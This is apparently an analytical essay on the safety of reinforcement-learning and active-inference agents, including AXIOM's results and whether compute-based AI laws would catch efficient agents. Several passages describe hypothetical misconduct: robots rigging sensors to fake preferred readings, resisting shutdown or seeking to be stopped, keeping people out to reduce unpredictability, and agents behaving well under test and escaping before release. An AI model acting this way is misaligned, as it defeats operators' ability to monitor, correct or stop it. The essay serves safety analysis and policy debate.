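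Knowledge of pathogens should take the agent longest to acquire, because experiments on living things are slow and a simulator contains only the biology its builders put in. But all three protections would end at once if the agent learned to read and got access to a library or the internet. Human writing could teach it what people value, but also contains information on how to harm them.

Dangerous abilities may emerge in simulation too suddenly for developers to react. In AlphaZero's training, for example, the version saved after 32,000 steps beat the version from 16,000 steps in all 100 of their games. AlphaZero went from treating a standard first move like any other to fully adopting it within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of its training. A developer who tested it every 100,000 steps would have seen random play at the first test and a player with many human concepts at the next. A simulation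 also reveals only the abilities that the agent can use in it. If a simulation contains no computers, developers can't use it to test how well the agent breaks into them.

### Joining the two kinds of system

Developers may combine the two approaches. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent could use a language model to pick actions while it plans, or to simulate and evaluate their consequences. AlphaProof and AgentOWL are already hybrids of this kind. The dangers of such a hybrid depend on what the language model does and what the rest of the system does.

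Suppose a language model proposes plans and a value function learned from reward chooses among them. This hybrid starts with the language model's knowledge of hacking and pathogens, so ignorance no longer makes it safer. The language model may rarely propose harmful plans, but that matters less as the planner considers more proposals. If only 1% of proposals would harm someone, a planner that considers 100 has a 63% chance of seeing at least one harmful plan, and it will pick that plan if the value function scores it highest.

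The language model could instead predict consequences. It might correctly foresee that people would be upset, but that prediction would affect the agent's choice only if the reward depended on their distress. The model could also turn an owner's instructions into a reward, which would let the agent benefit from language. The agent would then learn to exploit any instruction that the model translated badly, as it would exploit any other faulty reward.

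The agent's decisions could also become harder to understand. The proposals would be in English, but the reasons for choosing one would be encoded in a value function that nobody can read. If developers asked the language model to explain the choice, it could give a plausible account without having access to the real reason.

If the language model can veto proposals and blocks 90% of the harmful ones, the chance that at least one harmful proposal among the 100 gets through falls from 63% to about 10%, provided the learner isn't adapting to the veto. If a harmful plan sometimes gets past the language model and earns reward, the learner will favor similar plans. If the language model's own weights also change with experience, it may lose its safety training, as the self-trained models of Shao and colleagues did.

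A language model with a veto over the agent's plans would at least remain the model its makers tested if it were frozen while the agent trained. But it would impose the same limit that Silver and Sutton object to in human judges, because the agent could never carry out a good plan that the model mistook for a bad one.

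## Active inference: agents that minimize surprise instead of maximizing reward

Some researchers would rather build an agent that learns from its own actions without maximizing reward than use a language model with a veto to restrain one that maximizes it. Their main proposal is active inference, which comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston of University College London.

Friston began with living things, which survive only within a narrow range of conditions. A person's temperature is almost always close to 37 °C, so a reading of 42 °C is both improbable and dangerous. According to his free energy principle, anything that keeps itself in existence behaves as if it were avoiding improbable observations, or "surprise". An active inference agent has a model of the world that includes the observations it expects to make. When it observes something else, it can either correct the model or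 act to change what it observes. If the can-collecting robot's model predicts a charging battery but the gauge is falling, the robot could give up the prediction. When it instead drives to the dock to make the prediction come true, the prediction works as a goal.

### Scoring a plan

The surprise of an observation is −log p, where p is its probability. An observation with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits. Calculating surprise exactly is usually impractical, because the agent would have to consider every hidden cause that could have produced the observation. Instead, the agent adjusts its beliefs to minimize the variational free energy, a quantity that is never lower than the surprise.

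To choose between plans, the agent also needs a score for observations it hasn't made yet. This score is the expected free energy, G, which Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, split into two terms:

G(plan) = average of [−log p̃(o)] − average of D[belief after seeing o ‖ belief before]

Here o is a possible observation, and p̃(o) is the probability the designer assigns to it, which is higher for preferred observations. The first term is low when the plan leads to preferred observations. In the second term, D is the information gained, measured by how far an observation would move the agent's beliefs about hidden facts. The agent picks the plan with the lowest G.

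Suppose the building's owner has moved the charging dock to one of four corridors, and the robot doesn't know which. The robot's designer has given "charging" a preferred probability of 3/4 and "not charging" 1/4, so charging has a surprise of 0.42 bits and not charging has a surprise of 2 bits. The robot can try a corridor or look at a map that shows where the dock is.

| Situation | Action | Expected surprise | Information gained | G |
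|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock could be in any corridor | Look at the map | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| | Try a corridor at random | 1.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Robot has seen the map | Look at the map again | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| | Drive to the dock | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |

Looking at the map narrows four possible corridors to one, a gain of 2 bits of information, though it doesn't charge the battery. A corridor chosen at random has a one in four chance of being right, and a wrong guess still leaves three candidates. The robot therefore looks at the map first. Looking again would add no information, so it then drives to the dock.

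### What remains after translating preferences into reward

The first term of G is a reward in another form. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls it "expected value". The designer can set the reward for each observation to log p̃(o), or convert any table of rewards into preferences. Suppose the robot gets +1 for a can, 0 for nothing and −3 for a rescue. Raising e to each reward gives 2.72, 1 and 0.05, and dividing each by their sum gives preferred probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%. Over a fixed number of steps, an agent that "expects" to find a can on 72% of them will rank its options by this term just as the reward-maximizing robot does.

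The information term is a more substantial difference. An RL agent that plans two steps ahead would also look at the map, because that helps it charge later. But it would ignore a map of a building it will never enter, while an active inference agent would give that map some value. Unlike a curiosity bonus for prediction errors, the term doesn't reward watching random static, which reveals nothing about hidden facts. To calculate the term, the agent must represent its own uncertainty, while a standard value function stores only a best estimate. RL designers can add both features, and Millidge and colleagues note that they have often proposed rewards for information, but active inference includes both from the start.

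Supporters consider this an advantage because, in their view, exploration follows from the theory. Agents minimize free energy, they argue, and since the future is uncertain, an agent that plans must minimize expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues found a gap in this argument. They required any extension of free energy into the future to keep two properties of the original: it should measure the gap between the agent's beliefs and its model, and it should put an upper limit on surprise. The formula that satisfies both, which they call the free energy of the future, penalizes information gain instead of rewarding it. An agent that minimized it would pursue its preferences "while trying to explore as little as possible". The two formulas are related by

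expected free energy = free energy of the future − information gained

In the example, adding the information back gives 2.00 for looking at the map and 1.60 for trying a corridor, so the robot would guess a corridor. On this account, the formula includes exploration because someone chose to put it there.

*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) sets out one of the other derivations, in which expected free energy is an upper limit on the surprise of a system that is settling into equilibrium. Millidge and colleagues object that arguments of this type only move the problem, because the new starting point then needs its own justification. They don't dispute that the formula is useful.

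Their replacement measures the distance between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires. This keeps the exploration but subtly changes the goal. A robot with the preferences above would aim for cans on 72% of its steps and no more, which might make it less relentless than a reward-maximizer. It would also very slightly prefer needing a rescue 1% of the time to never needing one.

### The dark room

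A long-standing objection is that an agent built to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. The usual answer is that surprise depends on the agent's own model, and no animal's model predicts permanent darkness and hunger. For the robot, a closet is perfectly predictable, but the gauge reads "not charging" there, which means 2 bits of surprise per step, compared with 0.42 at the dock. The robot also has nothing to learn in the closet.

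This answer works, but it depends entirely on the preferences. If the designer had asked only for a quiet microphone and forgotten the battery, the closet would satisfy the agent's preferences. "Minimize surprise" therefore becomes a goal only once somebody has specified what the agent should find surprising, which is as difficult as writing a reward function.

### VERSES AI and its AXIOM agent

VERSES AI, a Vancouver company with Friston as its chief scientist, made the main attempt to sell active inference. Its product, Genius, was meant to make predictions and decisions for businesses. The company built an active inference model of financial markets for one global investment firm, according to *VERSES® Expands Commercial Relationship with Major Global Investment Firm* (2026).

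Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, presented the company's most ambitious research, an agent that learns simple video games from the screen. Tschantz, who had helped to show that expected free energy doesn't follow from the theory, worked on AXIOM too, and the agent uses that formula to plan. It has no neural network. Instead it sorts what it sees into clusters, at four levels:

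- Pixels belong to objects, each with a position, a color and a shape.
- Objects belong to types, so that what the agent learns about one ball applies to the next.
- Movements belong to a shared stock of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing.
- Events link an object, its nearest neighbor and the agent's action to the motion and reward that follow.

When no existing cluster explains an observation well enough, AXIOM adds one. Every 500 frames it looks for clusters it can merge. If the agent loses points when a ball lands at one spot on the bottom edge of the screen, and later at another, merging the two events can teach it that a ball landing anywhere on that edge loses points. AXIOM learns from each frame as it arrives, without gradient descent or a replay buffer, both of which the Alberta group would like to do without.

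VERSES researchers wrote the ten test games with help from a language model and ran all the comparisons themselves. Each agent got 10,000 steps per game, and each result is an average over ten runs. The researchers compared AXIOM with BBF, which Carmack chose as a baseline for his own proposed benchmark, and with Google DeepMind's DreamerV3, which learns a world model. The last column gives results for AXIOM without the information term in its planning.

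| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

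In Heins and colleagues' own figures, AXIOM clearly leads both competitors in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt but trails both in Cross and Drive. This contradicts their statement that it did at least as well as both in every game. In the other games, the results are too close or vary too much between runs to tell which system did best.

The last column is more damaging to the case for active inference, because AXIOM scored higher on average without its information term in eight of the ten games. Several of these differences are small enough to be chance, but the one in Cross isn't. Heins and colleagues explain that the term sometimes draws the agent to informative states that carry a penalty. The term might help over a longer run, since exploration lowers the score early on. Still, most of AXIOM's advantage in this test seems to come from the knowledge of objects that its designers built in,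 which an RL agent could also use.

AXIOM is also small, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It took 0.27 to 0.55 seconds per step to plan and learn, so a full run would last 45 to 92 minutes. On the same type of processor, a full run would take nearly three hours for DreamerV3 and about 22 minutes for BBF, which does no planning.

The company's advertising went further, claiming in *VERSES® Digital Brain Beats Google’s Top AI At “Gameworld 10k” Atari Challenge* (2025) that AXIOM was up to 60% better than DreamerV3, "97% more efficient" and 39 times faster at learning. The last two figures may come from a single measurement, because learning 39 times faster means taking 2.6% of the time, a saving of about 97%. According to a company summary, VERSES AI's agent needed 3,175 steps to become competent and DreamerV3 needed 24,207.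 Combined with the times in the paper, these step counts make AXIOM 14 to 30 times faster. The games were also not Atari games, despite the advertisement's title. Heins and colleagues name Atari as a harder domain that the method might reach once it can work out its basic assumptions for itself.

An outside firm, Soothsayer Analytics (2025), also tested AXIOM against DreamerV3 on the same games, and VERSES published its report. The firm's average for AXIOM in Aviate was −95, close to the paper's −90, and it also found AXIOM ahead in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. DreamerV3 won Cross and was marginally ahead in Drive and Impact. These tests suggest that the results are reproducible, but they don't show how AXIOM would do on games that other people designed.

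VERSES AI reported in a newsletter that Gary Marcus had praised the company for being willing to build innate structure into its models. Sutton's bitter lesson implies that this is a mistake, because built-in knowledge helps early but holds a system back later. AXIOM's results fit both views. It learned much faster than its competitors in some games, but Heins and colleagues confirmed that BBF and DreamerV3 improved with more training in the games where they were still playing at random after 10,000 steps.

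VERSES won't settle the question. Its founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, resigned in February 2026 (VERSES AI, 2026). In April the company licensed Genius and AXIOM to Prodigii AI for ten years in return for $350,000 plus at least $125,000 per quarter, according to *Prodigii Licenses VERSES® Technology* (2026). That would have brought in at least $5.35 million. On June 18 the company ended its AI research and canceled the license (VERSES AI, 2026). Friston resigned, as did the president and the technology chief, who had disagreed with the board over unpaid wages and other matters. The interim chief executive and the finance chief followed, and in July the company was still looking for a deal that would let it continue in some form (VERSES AI, 2026).

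The board blamed a shortage of money and the time it would take to finish a product, so the collapse is little evidence either way about whether the method works. The largest commercial effort behind the method is gone, but the code for AXIOM and its games is public.

### Would such an agent be safer?

The most convincing safety advantage is that people can inspect the agent's model. Heins and colleagues could map where AXIOM predicted it would gain or lose points. In one game, the map showed an area of predicted loss below the paddle, where the player misses the ball. They could also correct the model more directly than anyone could correct an OaK agent. When they set it in advance to allow for objects changing color, the agent recognized objects by shape and kept its skills.

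But AXIOM is readable because its designers chose its categories. Position, color and shape are enough for simple games, but nobody knows how to define "harm" or "consent" in those terms. The researchers next wanted to build a system that infers its own basic assumptions, which would probably be harder to read.

An active inference agent can still have a reward signal to seize. AXIOM receives the score as an observation and plans to make high scores likely. Removing the score wouldn't help much, because an agent that prefers certain observations can tamper with its sensors to get them. Suppose the robot's work keeps it away from the dock half the time. Its gauge then reads "charging" on half its steps, for an average surprise of 1.21 bits. If the robot rigs the gauge to read "charging" everywhere, the average falls to 0.42 bits. The information term gives it some reason to keep the gauge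 accurate, much as Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent had no lasting use for the delusion box. But this protection is weak here, because a robot that already knows when it is on the dock learns almost nothing from the gauge.

Millidge and colleagues mention that some researchers set the preferences over hidden states instead of observations. The robot's goal would then be a full battery, and rigging the gauge wouldn't fill it. This is close to Hibbard's proposal for RL agents and has the same weakness, though designers could find the state that represents a full battery more easily in a system like AXIOM than in OaK.

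The claim that active inference agents are cautious also comes from this version of the formula. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) divides expected free energy into risk and ambiguity. Risk is the gap between the states the agent predicts and the states it prefers, and ambiguity is how unpredictable its observations would be in the predicted states. Other things being equal, the robot would choose a lit corridor over a dark one where its camera might show anything. But penalizing ambiguity doesn't protect against rigged sensors, because a gauge that always reads the same is perfectly predictable.

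The same formula also sends the agent toward whatever it can learn from, including a staircase the robot has never tried. AXIOM lost points because of this tendency, but a real robot could injure someone. The replacement formula that Millidge and colleagues propose removes the penalty for ambiguity, so the agent's caution depends on how this mathematical dispute is resolved.

An agent can also reduce uncertainty by making the world more predictable. Millidge and colleagues describe adaptive action as "forcing reality to unfold" according to the agent's preferences. An office robot that could close the doors would have a reason to keep people out, because they are the least predictable part of its environment.

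Self-preservation may be the most serious problem, because the theory began as an account of how living things stay alive. A robot rewarded for collecting cans has a reason to stay on only if that helps it collect them. A designer who copied living things would include a charged battery and working sensors among the robot's preferences, and the robot would then protect them even if it had no cans left to collect. If a blank gauge has a preferred probability of 1 in 1,000, each blank reading adds about 10 bits of surprise, five times as much as a reading of "not charging". A robot that expected to keep receiving blank readings after a shutdown would go to a lot of trouble to prevent it.

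A small change to the formula reverses this. If the formula stops counting when the robot is off, being off adds nothing to the total the robot minimizes, while even the best observation adds 0.42 bits. A robot with nothing left to learn would then prefer to be off. The designer can also assign a preferred probability to "an operator has pressed the stop button". If that probability is too low, the robot will resist the operator, and if it is too high, the robot will look for ways to get itself stopped.

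## Whether rules based on computing power would notice such an agent

A company in a hurry may not apply the safeguards in the last few sections unless a law requires it. The main laws on advanced AI identify the models that need the most care by how much computation was used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each FLOP is one addition, multiplication or similar step on a pair of numbers. Legislators wrote these laws with language models in mind, and an agent that learned about as efficiently as a child could stay below every threshold.

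### Why regulators count operations

Nobody can list every task that a general AI system might perform, so regulators look for something easier to check. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), training computation has the advantage of combining a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. For many language models, a developer can estimate it as

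operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 1.54 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Developers have to reserve hardware in advance, so they know before training begins roughly how many FLOP a model will take. A regulator can therefore hear about a model before it exists, when its abilities can't yet be tested.

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that such thresholds are a poor guide to risk. The link between computation and ability is uncertain and keeps shifting, because better methods let small models do what only large ones could before. The Commission concedes that computation is an "imperfect proxy". The best answer to Hooker is that the threshold only decides which models get a closer look. A developer whose model is above it can argue that the model isn't dangerous, and the Commission can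 add models below the threshold or move it.

This answer works better for language models than for RL-first agents. The Commission chose its lowest threshold by looking at eight models, seven that generate language and one that generates images. A different learning algorithm could get far more or far less ability from the same computation.

### Which models the laws cover

| Law | Threshold for the heaviest duties | Type of model | Limit by company size | Status in October 2026 |
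|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | General-purpose AI model | None | Fines possible since August 2 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Foundation model | Revenue above $500 million a year | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Foundation model | Revenue above $500 million a year | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

Under the EU's law, a general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a working test, the Commission asks whether the model took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. It chose language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. The Commission says a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to play chess or video games, for example,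 does not count as general-purpose. Keen's Atari agent and a can-collecting robot would be excluded for the same reasons.

But the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A robot that could do nearly any job would count as general-purpose even if it had never produced a word and had taken little computation to train. The EU's definition would therefore cover a successful RL-first agent, but somebody would have to notice its generality first, because the working test would not flag it.

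The heaviest duties, which include testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents, apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Below that line, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law leaves out models that developers use only for research before putting them on the market. Internal use can count as putting a model on the market, but only if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. Internal use of an agent that is still learning in a laboratory would probably meet neither condition.

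According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's law covers a "foundation model" that its developer trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and made adaptable to a range of tasks. California uses the same term. An agent built to the OaK design would be meant for a range of tasks, but it would learn from each moment and then discard it, so it would have no data set in the ordinary sense. A court might decide that a long and varied stream of experience is a broad data set, but until then a company could argue either way.

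The revenue limit matters more. Under SB 53, only "large" developers must publish a safety framework and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. New York originally defined a large developer by computation but switched to California's test of more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Ineffable Intelligence could train an agent with 10²⁷ operations and still escape these duties, because it had only just raised its first funding. The California Legislature anticipated this problem in *California SB 53* (2025), which includes a finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose a serious catastrophic risk and that the state may then need more legislation.

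### How much computation would a brain-like agent need?

The human brain is the only working example of a general learner, so it offers a rough guide to how much computing power one needs. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several estimation methods. He gave most weight to estimates of the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%.

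Twenty years is about 630 million seconds. If an agent ran at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and learned as much from 20 years of experience as a person does, its training would take

10¹⁵ × 6.3 × 10⁸ = 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP

| FLOP per second | Total for 20 years | Compared with the EU's 10²⁵ | Compared with California's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 1,600 times below | 16,000 times below |
| 10¹⁵ | 6.3 × 10²³ | 16 times below | 160 times below |
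| 10¹⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 6 times above | 1.6 times below |
| 10²¹ | 6.3 × 10²⁹ | 63,000 times above | 6,300 times above |

On Carlsmith's central estimate, an agent with an adult's abilities would therefore stay well below both thresholds. In its examples, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. If an hour on one costs $2, the computing for all 20 years would cost about $700,000, which even a six-person company like Keen could afford.

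The weak point in this sum is the assumption that the agent learns as fast as a child. Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to run a brain-like system, and he warns that training a system usually takes far more. One network he mentions needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify an image but took about 10¹⁹ to train. A child also starts with whatever evolution provided, as Karpathy's zebra does, and the sum leaves out the computation that evolution took.

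AlphaGo Zero suggests how much difference this could make. It played 4.9 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for 20 years would play about 73,000, so the program played as many games as 67 such people. A general agent that needed 67 of these 20-year spans of experience, and ran at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would use 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games, or about 400 spans, and a general agent that needed as many would cross both thresholds. Whether the thresholds work therefore depends on how much experience an agent needs, and Sutton and Javed are trying to make agents learn a lot from little. If they succeed, the FLOP count will be a much weaker guide to what an agent can do.

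### What should the count include when learning never stops?

A language model's developer can add up the computation used in training once it ends. If the can-collecting robot learns throughout its life, training never ends, and the total depends on which computation regulators count.

The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with "the large pre-training run", which an agent built to the Alberta Plan wouldn't have. It counts everything the developer does to the model afterwards, including after release, as part of that life, and tells developers to keep monitoring the total computation. It also says that any computation that directly updates the weights should count. These rules suggest that learning after release adds to the total, but the passage of the AI Act that the Commission is interpreting refers to activities meant to improve the model "prior to deployment". This ambiguity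 hardly matters for a chatbot, which changes little after release, but it matters more for a robot that learns on every step, because it could do most of its training after it is sold.

The result also depends on whether regulators add up the computation that separate copies use to learn. Suppose a company trains one robot with 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP and sells 1,000 copies, each of which keeps learning at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If each copy learns alone, it adds about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP a year and reaches the EU's line after roughly 300 years. If the copies pool what they learn and their computation is counted together, they reach the EU's line in three and a half months and California's in a little over three years. The Commission says that a developer who merges the weights of several models must add up the computation behind all of them, so it would probably count a pooled fleet as one model.

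If each robot's copy learns separately, the owner, not the manufacturer, would be running the training. Under the EU's rules, anyone who modifies a model and puts it on the market becomes responsible for the result if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Read literally, the rules could make an owner who let the robot learn for seven years and then sold it responsible for a new general-purpose model. Nobody intended that, and a regulator would be unlikely to insist on it, but there is no better answer in the rules yet.

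American law is clearer about who does the training than about when it ends. California law counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Learning on a customer's premises without the developer's involvement doesn't fit this description well.

Two of the Commission's exemptions could also lower the count for an RL-first agent. Developers may leave out the computation that trains "auxiliary" models, such as value functions and reward models. This makes sense for a chatbot, whose developers stop using the value function after training. In the Alberta design, the value functions are a permanent part of the agent, so the Commission would have good reason not to treat them as auxiliary. Developers may also leave out the computation that trained a large model if they use that model only to teach a smaller one,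 a technique called distillation. Sutton expects companies to copy trained agents into new robots. Copying the weights would keep the full count, but the count for a small agent trained to imitate a large one would restart at zero. New York's first version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models, but legislators left them out of the final one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

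### A brain in a box in a basement

Byrnes, who criticized Silver and Sutton's plan for aligning agents, expects such an agent to fall much further below the thresholds than Carlsmith's central estimate implies. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that a small group will develop superintelligence with little computing power and almost no warning. People who worried about AI a decade or two earlier called this scenario a "brain in a box in a basement". Byrnes acknowledges that most AI safety researchers now consider it extremely unlikely.

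Byrnes thinks the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units, that starts out random and learns everything from vision to language. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in a fairly small genome, and people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same unmodified brain design. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found and that language models lack. Sutton similarly believes that the core of an architecture like OaK could fit into about five pages of code.

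Byrnes then argues that this algorithm will need very little computation. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a system as capable and as fast as a person, and could even train it from scratch. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computation that language models needed in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²² FLOP, or one five-hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. He thinks that in practice a team would use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. By the Commission's method that is 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and at $2 an hour for each H100 it would cost less than $7,000.

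Byrnes also expects that turning the first impressive version into a superintelligent one would take little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. A language model gets human abilities quickly by imitating people but then has trouble going further, whereas an agent that starts from nothing has to reach human understanding by itself. Byrnes thinks an algorithm that can do this will surpass humans with more training and a few adjustments, as AlphaZero did in Go. He therefore expects the agent to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent in at most two years, and possibly in a single training run. It might escape while its developers were still testing it, before they had put it on the market.

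If he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such an agent once the method became known, and watching the large data centers would help only slightly. Public campaigns against language models could make things worse. Byrnes says that researchers who want to replace language models already describe their work as safer. He thinks they sincerely believe this, and he expects them to convince regulators too.

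### Would there be a warning?

One reader objected in a comment on Byrnes's essay that developers will probably have an inefficient version of the new method before an efficient one, and will run it on the biggest computers they can get. If the first version needs 1,000 times as much computation as a brain to match a human expert, it will take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cross every threshold. The same reader estimated that a Go program needs 30 to 300 times more computation to get from the level of a skilled player to far beyond the best one. If the same ratio held for an agent that reached a skilled person's level at 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, it would need 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to become superhuman, so it would cross the EU's threshold by then even if regulators had missed it at human level.

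Byrnes answers that a new method will struggle to get much attention or earn much until it can do something that language models can't. But ten months after his essay, investors gave Ineffable $1.1 billion despite its lack of results. By renting H100s at $2 an hour, the company could reach 10²⁵ FLOP for about $11 million and 10²⁶ for about $110 million, a tenth of what it raised. It has also arranged to rent Google's newest hardware, which suggests that Silver expects to need more than a gaming card. Oak Lab is much closer to Byrnes's scenario, since its long-term aim is a 20-watt agent.

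Small RL systems also show little sign so far that a general learner is nearly ready. Keen's policies lost skill when they were moved to a second robot of the same design, and Carmack complained that programs start each new game as beginners. Byrnes can reply that this is to be expected until somebody finds the missing idea. That is true, but it makes his prediction hard to test in advance. He estimates that the new method will arrive in 5 to 25 years, and says nobody really knows.

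Finding the idea and putting it to use would also take more computation than one training run. A team may have to train thousands of failed agents before one works, and it would then need hardware for every copy it wanted to run. A million copies at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each would occupy about two million H100s. But the thresholds aren't designed to measure either kind of computation. The Commission explicitly leaves out experiments that contribute only through what people learn from them, and running a copy counts only if the copy is still learning. A regulator who wanted to detect this computation would have to ask cloud companies about their customers' total use, which would miss a team that owned its own machines.

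How quickly a new method matures is also uncertain. Researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and chatbots followed in 2022, according to the timeline in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. The essay argues that people shouldn't assume AI is far away just because it needs another breakthrough, and Byrnes uses a similar five-year span to make the same point. But five years is fairly long for regulators. The EU first drafted its AI Act in 2021, and it came into force in 2024.

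### Other ways to find such agents

Regulators could assess abilities directly. The EU's power to designate models already allows this, and the Commission says it may use benchmarks in future. Most existing tests require language, but interactive games like those in ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions, would suit an agent without language. A good result from an agent trained with little computation would be a particularly clear warning. But somebody has to submit the agent for testing, and an agent that keeps learning may acquire dangerous abilities after it passes.

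A rule based on company size could use money raised or spent on research instead of revenue. That rule would cover Ineffable, which investors have valued at $5.1 billion. But a limit low enough to include Keen, which raised $20 million, would also include thousands of ordinary startups.

Governments could also require companies to report certain research results, such as an agent that learns many unrelated tasks from scratch with unusually little computation. Byrnes thinks it is hopeless to regulate people who experiment with small models and publish their work online. He points out that the United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, which spread anyway, and that courts struck down the restrictions as unconstitutional. A duty to report would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing, but it would work only if companies recognized important results.

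In a 2024 article in *Science*, Cohen, whose argument about reward tampering came up earlier, joined Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in proposing to regulate the type of agent itself. They argue that governments should not let anyone build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long horizons. They doubt that testing could make such agents acceptable, because an agent that plans well enough might behave during the test and misbehave later.

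This proposal targets the feature that made tampering and resisting shutdown worthwhile in the earlier examples, and it applies whether or not the agent learned from text. It would also distinguish between RL-first designs. Keen's Atari agent discounts reward so steeply that it effectively looks ahead only about three seconds. The Alberta Plan's average-reward objective doesn't limit how far ahead an agent looks, so an agent built to it would fall under the rule once it was capable enough.

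Regulators would still have to judge whether an agent was "capable enough", either from computation or from tests. They would also have to define the horizon in hours instead of steps, because an agent with Keen's discount factor would look about four days ahead if each step were an hour-long skill. The rule would also cover language models that plan, and their makers would oppose it strongly, since they are now trying to sell agents that can work alone for days.
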